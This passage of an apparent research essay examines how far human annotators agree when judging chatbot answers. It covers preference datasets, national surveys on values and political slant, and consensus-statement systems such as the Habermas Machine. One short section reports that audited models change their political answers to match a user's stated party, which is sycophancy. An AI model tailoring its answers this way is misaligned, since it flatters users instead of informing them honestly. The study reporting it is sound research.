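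Some of the highest published figures come from data that developers had already filtered for agreement. The initial helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2* (2024) had a weighted kappa of 0.47. The developers raised it to 0.71 through quality measures, during which they and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), in which annotators compared the answers directly, the developers kept only the three most similar annotations of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. Kappa was then 0.84, and it rose to 0.88 after they also removed pairs with no overall preference. A larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.89 over 40,476 pairs.

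Suppose five annotators rate a pair −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour A and positive numbers favour B. Keeping only the three most similar ratings (1, 1 and 2) turns a three-to-two vote for B into a unanimous one. This gives a cleaner label if the two dissenters were careless, but erases a real disagreement if they sincerely preferred A. In both cases, kappa calculated from the remaining ratings measures how consistent the training data are rather than how often annotators agree.

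### The same person, twice

Few studies have shown people the same pair of chatbot answers twice to separate slips from settled preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had asked in the past, and one of the answers drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

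People seem to be more consistent when they rate how similar two answers are. When annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the same pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. So at least some annotators can apply a standard consistently. But on a preference scale, a one-point shift can turn a slight preference into a tie.

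We can estimate how often people would disagree without errors if we assume that each person has a settled preference on every pair and records the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. A person then gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so a repeat rate of 68% implies that e is 20%. The same assumption lets us work out how often two people's preferences differ when their recorded choices differ on 37% of pairs, as in the early Anthropic data.

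| Error rate | Same choice when asked again | Real disagreement | Share of recorded disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 34% | 92% |
| 10% | 82% | 30% | 80% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 23% | 63% |
| 20% | 68% | 14% | 38% |

About 40% to 90% of the disagreement would remain, depending on the error rate. I would not put much weight on the bottom row, because it combines ten people's choices about personalised answers with a different dataset. In that study, switching from a preference to a tie also lowered the repeat rate, though it is a smaller change than a reversal. A 20% error rate also cannot hold everywhere, because two people with identical preferences would then agree only 68% of the time, and MT-Bench annotators agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie.

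Errors are also more likely on some pairs than on others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that 404 people who answered the same moral questions in at least three sessions changed their answers more often in scenarios they considered difficult. Eye movements suggest a similar pattern when people compare chatbot answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, while those who re-read the text were more likely to agree. Someone who hesitates between two answers before picking one may have no settled preference to report, so their choice is not exactly a mistake.

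Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people's ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100, for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such cases (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain as considered judgement. Because these scores are for single answers, a 15-point change doesn't necessarily reverse which of two answers a person prefers.

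After Wu's participants chose an answer, the page that asked for their reason sometimes showed the other answer as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 cases where this happened. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". Some participants who did not object had not forgotten their original choice, since they gave reasons that fitted it. The experiment therefore shows that people will defend a choice they did not make, but not that they had no preference.

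Removing inconsistent annotators can also remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues tried it on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. On a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If inconsistency were random noise around a common view, the two halves would have had similar averages. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

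### A hundred raters for one conversation

When only four annotators judge each pair, a lone dissenter may be careless or may hold a view shared by a quarter of the population. Having more raters makes it easier to tell which. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

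The DICES raters judged whether a single reply was safe, not which of two replies was better, so their ratings measure acceptability and cannot show that one reply dominates another. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", so on average about 34 of the 104 raters considered a conversation unsafe. The testers were trying to provoke unsafe replies, so an ordinary conversation would presumably divide people less.

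With this many raters, chance is unlikely to explain an even split on a conversation. If everyone agreed that a reply was safe but 5% of raters answered wrongly by mistake, about five out of 104 would call it unsafe, far fewer than half. But the scoring rule magnifies small errors, because each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms and a single "yes" counted as rating the whole conversation unsafe. With a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question, about 15% of raters would rate a harmless conversation unsafe.

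Trust and safety experts also rated the conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in only 4% was it the other way round. Random slips alone would not produce such a lopsided pattern. The experts may have had a stricter standard, which would be a real difference, or they may have noticed risks that the crowd missed, in which case explaining those risks might resolve the disagreement.

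Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Nobody asked the raters to judge the conversations again or to discuss them, so we can't use DICES to estimate what share of the disagreement would remain if they did. The dataset does show how many raters were in the minority, whereas a majority label of "safe" would be the same whether three people objected or fifty.

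### Comparison with the shared-quality model

Under the shared-quality model, two people choose the same answer two-thirds of the time if shared quality and personal taste vary equally. The rates above fall on both sides of this, so no single balance between quality and taste fits all of these tasks. In the model, agreement of 56% implies that shared quality accounts for about 19% of the variation in each person's preference, while 63% implies 40% and 81% implies 83%.

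MultiPref lets us test the model with four people instead of two. Weighted kappa equals the correlation between annotators' ratings when they use the scale in the same way on average, so we can use 0.27 as ρ in the model. The model then predicts that two people will choose the same answer 59% of the time, and that all four will do so on 26% of answer pairs. In the data, all four gave the same verdict on about 21% of pairs, but they could also call a tie. Four people choosing between two answers at random would agree on 12.5% of pairs. The model predicts that ten people with the same correlation would be unanimous on about 6%.

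The rough match is weak evidence for the model, because several of its assumptions fail. For example, it doesn't allow ties. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers do too, the model predicts that the two groups will choose opposite answers about a quarter of the time. Jha found this on 9% of such pairs. Many of the predicted disagreements probably appear in the data as a tie on one side.

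It also counts careless votes as personal taste. If annotators made fewer mistakes, the correlation and the predicted unanimity would both rise, even if no one's values changed. Coarse rating scales also lower the measured correlation, because rounding hides some of what annotators' ratings have in common.

In the model, personal tastes are also independent of each other. The gap between expert and crowd raters in DICES suggests that people with the same training tend to have similar tastes. If so, adding people like those already in the group would reduce unanimity by less than the model predicts, and adding someone from a different background would reduce it by more.

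The model does explain why averages can be stable when individual judgments are not. Personal tastes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, as they do when a large group votes on one pair. Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref separately by the experts' votes and the crowdworkers' votes, and the two rankings were identical. Six chatbots are relatively easy to rank consistently, however. Jha estimates that with twenty chatbots spread over the same range of win rates, changing the annotators would almost certainly change the order somewhere.

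If a large gap in shared quality makes people agree, experts and crowdworkers should disagree less when a strong chatbot competes with a weak one, but Jha's results did not support this prediction. Jha divided the comparisons into three groups by the gap between the two chatbots. The expert and crowdworker majorities differed on 48%, 50% and 51% of pairs, with the most disagreement where the gap was widest. A strong chatbot does not beat a weak one on every request, so the average gap between two chatbots may be a poor measure of the gap between two particular answers. A direct test would need a measure of each answer's quality that does not come from the same votes.

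## What national surveys show about shared and conflicting preferences

Most of the people behind the figures above are paid to judge chatbot answers, and their preferences may differ from the rest of the public's. Two surveys recruited much broader samples. In one, people in five countries chose between answers to everyday requests. In the other, Americans gave their views on the political slant of chatbot answers. Neither survey was designed to count comparisons on which everyone agreed, but both offer evidence about which answers could win wide support.

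### Everyday requests in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. This team, based mostly at Meta, is different from the one that studied diverging preferences among annotators. Each participant saw 20 of 60 requests, such as how to change a flat tyre, and chose a favourite from four short answers to each. Meta's model Llama 3.3 wrote all four. One was its default answer, written without any instruction about values. The researchers picked the other three from a batch written to reflect different values. Two came from opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced.

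For 70% of the requests, the answers varied along one of two dimensions of values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

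These values can show up in ordinary advice. When a user asks how to do well on the SAT, the American college entrance test, the traditional answer recommends discipline, hard work and trusted teachers. The secular-rational answer recommends critical thinking over memorising, and the balanced answer recommends working hard and analysing practice tests.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues scored a secular-rational answer as 1, a balanced answer as 0.5 and a traditional answer as 0, then averaged each person's scores. They scored the second dimension the same way, with self-expression as 1 and survival as 0. In every country the scores peaked once, around "balanced", but many people were far from it in each direction. The distributions were similar in all five countries, so nearly all the variation was between people in the same country.

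### The popularity of the default answer

These scores leave out every choice of the default answer, which was often the most popular of the four.

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default | Chance that two people both choose it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | at least 37% |
| Italy | 53% | at least 28% |
| France | 51% | at least 26% |
| Brazil | 45% | at least 20% |
| India | 35% | at least 12% |

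If people had chosen at random, the default would have received 25%. The last column shows each share squared, which is the minimum chance that two people who see the same request both choose the default. It is a minimum because the default was presumably more popular on some requests than on others, which raises that chance.

Someone who chooses the default prefers it to each of the other three answers, so the default is the Condorcet winner on any request where more than half of people choose it. In the United States, this must have happened on more than a fifth of the requests. Even if everyone had chosen the default on a fifth of them and exactly half had chosen it on the rest, its average share would have been only 60%.

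The answers suggest why the default did so well. On the flat tyre, the survival answer introduces a step-by-step guide but stops before the first step. The balanced answer encourages the user to become more self-sufficient, and the self-expression answer suggests that changing a tyre can be meditative. Only the default explains how to loosen the nuts, jack up the car and fit the spare. When a user asks for a summary of the 2023 Women's World Cup, only the default gives the result of the final, which Spain won 1–0 against England. Anyone who wants to change a tyre or know who won has a reason to prefer the default, whatever their values, so it had an advantage in shared quality.

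But even in the United States, people chose one of the other three answers over the default 39% of the time. If the default had been equally popular on every request, ten randomly chosen Americans would all have chosen it only 0.7% of the time.

### How much of the spread is taste

Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the default. It usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so the menu often contained two answers from that end and only one from the other. But leaving it out means each person's score rests on very few choices. An average participant saw 14 requests on the two dimensions, or about seven on each if evenly divided. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have about three choices left per dimension.

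With so few choices, scores would spread out even if nobody cared about the values. Suppose each person made three choices, picking at random among the three remaining answers. About 26% would score exactly 0.5, and 30% would score at least a third of the scale away from 0.5. Scores in every country would form a hump around "balanced", with many people on either side. The published pattern therefore doesn't show how much people's values differ. A better test would split each person's choices in two and check whether the halves agree, though it would need more choices per person to be precise.

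Some evidence suggests that people did care. In a smaller, earlier study of about 200 people in each country, participants also wrote the replies they would have liked to receive. The researchers coded the values in these replies and found that the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions were especially useful for distinguishing people's preferences. These dimensions became well known because they separate countries, but they did not separate them in the main survey. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests were everyday and non-political. They also acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on other grounds.

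The same problem affects the survey's best-known figure, that answers from 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. To calculate it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues scored the models' answers to the same requests, took the lowest model score on each dimension, and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The models' English answers were almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, so these minimums were close to 0.5. People making three random choices per dimension would reach 0.5 on a given dimension 63% of the time and on both 40% of the time. So a figure of about 41% could arise without any difference in values.

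Americans chose the default, an ordinary model answer, 61% of the time. The 41% figure is compatible with this because it excludes every choice of the default. It therefore doesn't mean that the other 59% of people would reject what the models write.

The finding about the models is better supported. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer leaned further towards a given value than the balanced answer did. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time on the answers shown to participants. By this measure, all 21 models leaned the same way in English. They leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

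### What a narrow menu hides

If models lean the same way, so do the answers that developers show to annotators. Developers usually generate these answers by running a model several times on the same request, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four ordinary samples included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer only 30%, averaged across models. More randomness did not reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its samples with "Of course!" and then asked what was on the user's mind.

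An invented example shows what such a menu can hide. It builds on a case from Zhang, Milli and colleagues in which a user says they are struggling with a loss, and some people want a religious reply while others want a secular one. Nadia is religious and Paul is not, and each rates four replies from 1 to 7.

| | Secular but vague | Secular and clear | Religious and clear | Asks what gives the user comfort |
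|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Paul | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

When Nadia and Paul choose between only the two secular replies, both prefer the clear one. A researcher might conclude from this that they have the same taste. Adding the religious reply reveals a conflict, because Nadia prefers it to the clear secular reply and Paul does not.

The same narrow menu also leaves out a better option. Both people rate the last reply above the clear secular one, 5 to 4 and 7 to 6, but nobody can choose it until someone writes it. Nadia still prefers the religious reply, so the conflict remains. But if acceptable means a rating of 5 or more, the last reply is the only one that both find acceptable.

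Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a simple way to make a model's answers more varied. They asked it to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. This makes the answers negatively correlated, meaning that when a set includes one type of answer, it is less likely to include similar ones. The share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

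If every ordinary sample had the same chance of being traditional, a 15% chance of at least one in four would mean about 4% per sample, so matching the 60% would take about 23 samples. The real number would be higher if some requests almost never draw a traditional answer, because extra samples would help little with those.

The menu also limits what a chatbot can learn. To test this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o act as an annotator with a fixed preference, for example always choosing the most traditional answer on the menu, so they knew what the training should recover. They trained a small Llama model on these choices and checked how often its new answers were more traditional than the original model's, where 50% means no change. The rate was 49% with menus sampled from one model, 56% with menus drawn from 21 models, and 81% with diverse menus from a single model. Adding more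 models helped little because their answers mostly leaned the same way.

A set of answers deliberately chosen to differ introduces its own bias, because it will probably divide people more than the answers they normally see.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used diverse menus to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each choice is between four answers. In the first turn of a conversation, three come from the diverse method and one is a default answer. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of cases, and these explanations could help researchers tell a difference in values from a misread request.

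The most useful data on unanimity come from 2,582 requests, each with a fixed set of answers that at least ten people judged. If ten people chose at random from four answers, they would all pick the same one about once in 262,000 requests. Even a few unanimous choices among the 2,582 requests would therefore be strong evidence of a shared standard.

The votes record only each person's favourite, so when no answer is the favourite of more than half the group, we can't tell from them whether there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose four people choose the traditional answer, four the secular-rational one and two the default. The balanced answer gets no votes, so it comes last in a count of favourites. But if it is everyone's second choice, it is the Condorcet winner, because it beats the traditional and secular-rational answers by six to four each and the default by eight to two.

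Zhang, Milli and colleagues leave testing social choice methods on these votes to future work, and later papers have used the dataset for other purposes. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another international dataset, used Community Alignment to train models for particular countries but kept only the requests that annotators wrote themselves. That makes sense for learning what people in Brazil or India care about, but it discards the prepared requests, which were meant to show how much people disagree about the same answers.

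*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether annotators favour answers that agree with them. In its English-language sample of requests that contained a claim, the chosen answer agreed with the annotator more than a rejected one did in 16.5% of comparisons, less in 15.7% and equally in the remaining two-thirds. These results show little sign of a preference for agreement, which would be an obvious source of conflict between users with different opinions. But annotators had few chances to show such a preference, because the answers usually did not differ in how much they agreed.

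The number of unanimous votes in Community Alignment depends partly on how the researchers chose the requests and the annotators. The instructions for generating the prepared requests ruled out politics, physical and mental health and several other sensitive topics, which probably removed some of the sharpest conflicts. The annotators were also less representative than the survey's participants. For example, 69% of the annotators in India were men, though the dataset includes smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

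The researchers also included attention tests, where they expected everyone to agree because only one answer on the menu was relevant. An example is a requested school essay next to a recipe, a joke and an offer to book a cruise. They removed annotators who failed two or more of these tests. People can vote unanimously on such a menu, but that doesn't show how often they agree when all four answers make sense.

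### How Americans see the slant of political answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied topics that Community Alignment's prepared requests avoid. They asked 24 language models about 30 political issues, including school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the slant of the answers without being told which model had written them, making 18 judgements each and 180,126 in total.

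*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 topics. Republicans saw a stronger slant and perceived it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats perceived it in those of seven. Participants saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. In one answer they saw as left-leaning, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

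Here people agree about what the answers are like, but they may still disagree about which answer is better. A Democrat, for example, may recognise an answer as left-leaning and like it for that reason.

### Whether neutrality was better for everyone

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. A neutral answer on the death penalty from one of Google's models included strong arguments on both sides and a note that the states remain divided. Harrison reports that users saw less bias in such answers, rated their quality higher and trusted them more.

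The results by party are less even. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant "particularly among Republicans". Users on average became more interested in using the models in future, but the only rise by party that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mention is a modest one among Republicans. The evidence therefore suggests that neutrality was better on average, most clearly for Republicans, but doesn't show that it was better for everyone.

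A group's average can rise while many of its members lose, so even an average gain in all three groups would not show that everyone was better off. Suppose people's gains from a neutral answer follow a normal distribution. If the average gain is half a standard deviation, 31% of people are worse off. The average gain would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations before we could expect fewer than one person in 10,000 to lose. To find out whether anyone lost, researchers would have to show each person both versions of an answer and ask which they would rather have received.

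In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the survey, which covered major models released by late summer 2025 and gives stronger evidence at the level of groups. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other group did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest average ratings to unslanted answers. If each group were a single person with these average ratings, unslanted answers would strictly dominate slanted ones.

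In the spatial model, we would expect this if slanted answers lay further to one side than the typical member of any group wanted. Moving an answer towards the middle could still take it further from people at the edge of a group, such as a committed opponent of the death penalty who wants the chatbot to call it wrong.

The ratings may also exaggerate how much people value neutrality. The survey measures perceived slant, and people may be less likely to notice slant in answers they agree with. Some answers counted as unslanted may therefore be ones their readers agreed with. This problem affects the experiment with the neutrality instruction less, because the researchers changed the answers directly.

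Neutrality can also make an answer worse. Hall recalls that Google's Gemini did not pick either when asked in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more. Such an evasive answer loses shared quality because it omits something almost everyone knows to be true. Hall recommends neutrality for questions that depend on competing values and clear statements where the evidence is overwhelming. People may disagree about which questions are which, so one reader may find an answer balanced while another thinks it avoids a plain fact.

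### Length, reputation and the person asking

Whether an answer can satisfy both parties depends partly on how long it can be. In 2026 the Washington Post tested ChatGPT's political balance with instructions that included a limit of 30 words per answer. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic repeated the test with the same instructions and got similar results. Without the word limit, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the newspaper's instructions it fell to 34%. Like a narrow menu of options, a strict word limit makes it hard to include an answer that sets out both sides properly.

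A chatbot's reputation can also affect how people judge its answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that led some Americans to think ChatGPT was biased towards the other party. Both Democrats and Republicans then perceived more of this bias, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided much of this problem by hiding the models' names. In everyday use people know which chatbot they are reading, so they may trust the same neutral answer less than respondents did in the survey.

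Two users who ask a chatbot the same question may not get the same answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the political questions fixed and changed only what the user said about themselves. Six leading models leaned left by default but moved to the right of centre when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. A survey that shows everyone the same anonymous answers can measure whether people agree about them, but two users who tell a chatbot who they are may never see the answers they would have disagreed about.

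## Experiments in which models write statements for divided groups

A chatbot can tell two users different things, but some groups need one shared text. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, have tested whether a language model can write a consensus statement, a text meant to win agreement from people with different opinions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first system of this kind. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and divided them into 746 groups of four or five. In each round, a group considered one political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads.

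1. Each member rates a one-sentence position ("We should lower the speed limit on roads") from 1, strongly disagree, to 7, strongly agree. They then have five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads the question and the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that member will agree with it. It does this for every member and every draft.
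4. A social welfare function, which turns the members' predicted agreement into one score for the group, picks a draft.
5. The members rate the chosen draft for agreement and quality, alongside statements from simpler systems.

This reward model takes the reader's opinion into account, which an ordinary one does not, so it can predict that two people will disagree about the same draft.

### From the mean to the minimum

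The welfare function belongs to a family with one adjustable number, α. If u_1, …, u_n are the members' predicted levels of agreement, the group's score for a draft is

W = ((u_1^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean. As α grows, low values count for more, and W approaches the minimum, which is the agreement of the least satisfied member. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the score is the n-th root of the product of the values.

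The teachers' ratings of the four phone rules show what the choice of α does.

| | A (7, 2, 6) | B (3, 7, 4) | C (5, 5, 5) | D (4, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Root of the product (α = 1) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| α = 2 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Draft A beats B when α is below 1, ties with it at 1 and loses when α is above 1. A weakly dominates D and ranks above it at every finite α, but the minimum gives them the same score because it ignores any gain that leaves the least satisfied person no better off. Like a threshold of acceptability, every member of the family treats one person's 5 as equal to another's.

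### How often everyone agreed

Many rounds had little conflict to resolve. On topics the models had been trained on, all members were already on the same side of the position in 49.4% of rounds, before they saw any statement. If five people chose sides at random, they would all agree 6.25% of the time. On new topics the figure was 62.9%, but those groups had only four members, which makes unanimity more likely.

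On the familiar topics, Bakker and colleagues then counted the divided rounds in which a system wrote at least one statement that every member at least slightly agreed with.

| System | Divided rounds with a statement that everyone accepted |
|---|---|
| Full system | 40.8% |
| Same trained model, without choosing among 16 drafts | 31.9% |
| Untrained model, shown three examples | 31.6% |
| Untrained model, no examples | 33.8% |

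People on opposite sides of a policy could often accept the same text. A model with no special training could write such a text in about a third of divided rounds. The full system failed in 59% of divided rounds, or about 30% of all rounds.

Some details of the count make unanimity look easier to reach than it was. The formula ignores neutral ratings, so a statement that one member neither liked nor disliked can still count as unanimous. Members also rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped the 31% of evaluation participants whose two sets of ratings matched poorly. If the remaining members counted as the whole group, a group of five had on average only about 3.4 members to satisfy. Another detail makes unanimity look harder, because the researchers silently left one or two members' opinions out of some prompts. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half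 a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale.

In a separate test, group members rated three of the system's statements and the opinions that the other members had written. Participants rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion by someone else in 65% of comparisons, and in 59.5% on new topics. These figures describe individual preferences, and members of the same group could have different favourites among the three statements. Even if all four members had shared a favourite, and each independently had a 65% chance of preferring it to the others' opinions, all four would have done so only 18% of the time. The opinions were also fairly easy to beat because they were not attempts at consensus.

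### One group on smoking

Bakker and colleagues published the ratings of one group of four that considered a ban on smoking at home. Three members opposed the ban and one, the third member, wanted it. The table shows how they rated three of the statements.

| Member | No ban in the home | Ban if children are present | Ban in the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
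| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The full system wrote the first statement, which accepts a ban in public places but calls the home a private space. By these ratings, it strictly dominates the second statement, even though the third member disagrees with both. It doesn't dominate the third statement, which that member much prefers. Choosing the first statement over the second is therefore an improvement for everyone, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the first and third. Three of the four rating differences between the first two statements are a single point, which could be noise.

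The second statement, which bans smoking in only some homes and so looks like the natural compromise, pleased the third member even less than the outright refusal did. That member may have thought a partial ban missed the point, or the first statement may simply have been better written.

### Why the choice of formula hardly mattered

In the smoking example, the first statement has both the highest mean and the highest minimum, which seems to be common. Bakker and colleagues compared versions of the system that picked drafts by the mean, by the product and by the minimum. Picking by the minimum did not help the least satisfied member, though it should have if the members' interests in the drafts had conflicted sharply. The only reliable difference was that the least satisfied member liked the drafts picked by the mean better.

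One explanation is that the 16 drafts differ mostly in qualities that all members value, so a draft that suits the average member also suits the dissenter. The comparison with the simpler systems supports this, because choosing among drafts by the mean raised the group's lowest rating as well as its average. Bakker and colleagues give much the same explanation.

But one model wrote all 16 drafts from the same opinions. If every draft sides with the three members who oppose a ban, none will suit the member who wants one, whichever formula is used to choose among them. The members can then disagree little about the drafts while disagreeing sharply about the policy.

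The reward model's training may also have made the minimum unreliable. The model learns from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so it learns how one person's scores differ from each other but not how they compare with anyone else's. Suppose it gives drafts X and Y scores of 2 and 4 for Ana, and 5 and 3 for Ben. Y then has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. Adding 3 to both of Ana's scores would fit her preference for Y equally well, but would give X the higher minimum, 5 to 3. The drafts' means are equal in both cases, because adding a constant to one person's scores raises every draft's mean by the same amount. The experiment may therefore have tested a poor estimate of the minimum.

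### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this design into the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

The machine replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. The reward model predicts how each member would rank 16 drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the rankings. It compares the drafts two at a time by majority and picks the one that beats every other, called the Condorcet winner, if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it decides by their strength. The rule needs only rankings, so nobody has to compare one person's enthusiasm with another's. *Can AI Mediation Improve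 Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for the change, and adds that welfare functions may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

Members see the winners of several such elections and rank them for themselves. Each then writes a private critique of the group's favourite, and the machine uses the critiques to write revised statements. Members rank these too, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. In three sets of groups, they chose the revised one 64% to 68% of the time.

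Tessler and colleagues tested whether people liked revised statements merely because they had worked on them. They gave 50 new groups both statements that a machine had revised using their critiques and statements revised without them. The groups ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques helped.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and asked one member of each to write statements for the other five, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators had some training but were not professionals.

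A 56% preference rate is a majority but far from unanimous. If five group members chose independently at that rate, all five would prefer the machine's statement about 6% of the time. Members of a group read the same two texts, so their choices are probably correlated and the true figure is probably higher. The data are public, so anyone could calculate how often whole groups preferred the machine's statement.

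### What the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues also measured where each opinion and group statement stood on the question. They used a program to convert each text into 768 numbers, then located it along a line from a plain "yes" to a plain "no" in the resulting space. On this line, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions.

In the spatial model, moving a statement that is already within that range cannot please everyone, so any further improvement for all would have to come from something else, such as clearer reasons. The measure is rough, accounting for only 41% of the variation in the positions people gave themselves.

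The same method estimates how much weight a statement gives to the smaller side of the group. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement leans towards the majority, which draws critiques from the minority, and the revision then addresses those critiques.

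Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this holds only on average. In a particular group, the Schulze method can still override a minority, however strongly that minority feels. Suppose three members of a group of five slightly prefer a partisan statement to a compromise, and the other two rank the partisan statement last out of 16. The partisan statement wins if it also beats each of the other 14 by majority vote.

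Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can block a statement if there is a large enough share of the possible statements that every member prefers to it, and larger coalitions need a smaller share.

| Coalition in a group of five | Share of statements they must all prefer |
|---|---|
| One person | more than 80% |
| Two people | more than 60% |
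| Three people | more than 40% |
| Everyone | more than 0% |

The two people in the example can block the partisan statement because they both prefer 15 of the 16 statements (94%) to it. The last row is dominance, because the whole group can block a statement as soon as everyone prefers some other statement that the model has a real chance of writing. The veto core therefore excludes dominated statements and also gives smaller coalitions a weaker protection. Chooi and colleagues prove that some statements always remain unblocked if every coalition must meet a slightly higher threshold.

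One study tested voting rules on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes picked statements that sizeable coalitions would block. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually did well, but they did much less well when the models were poorly matched to the population. Because the people were invented, real groups might behave differently.

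Chooi and colleagues also ask whether 16 drafts are enough. For five people with unrelated tastes, the earlier estimate was that it would take about 150 random attempts to find an output that everyone prefers to a typical one. The model is given everyone's reasons, so its drafts are not random, but nothing in the design ensures that they cover the compromises a minority would want.

### Accepting a statement and wanting a policy

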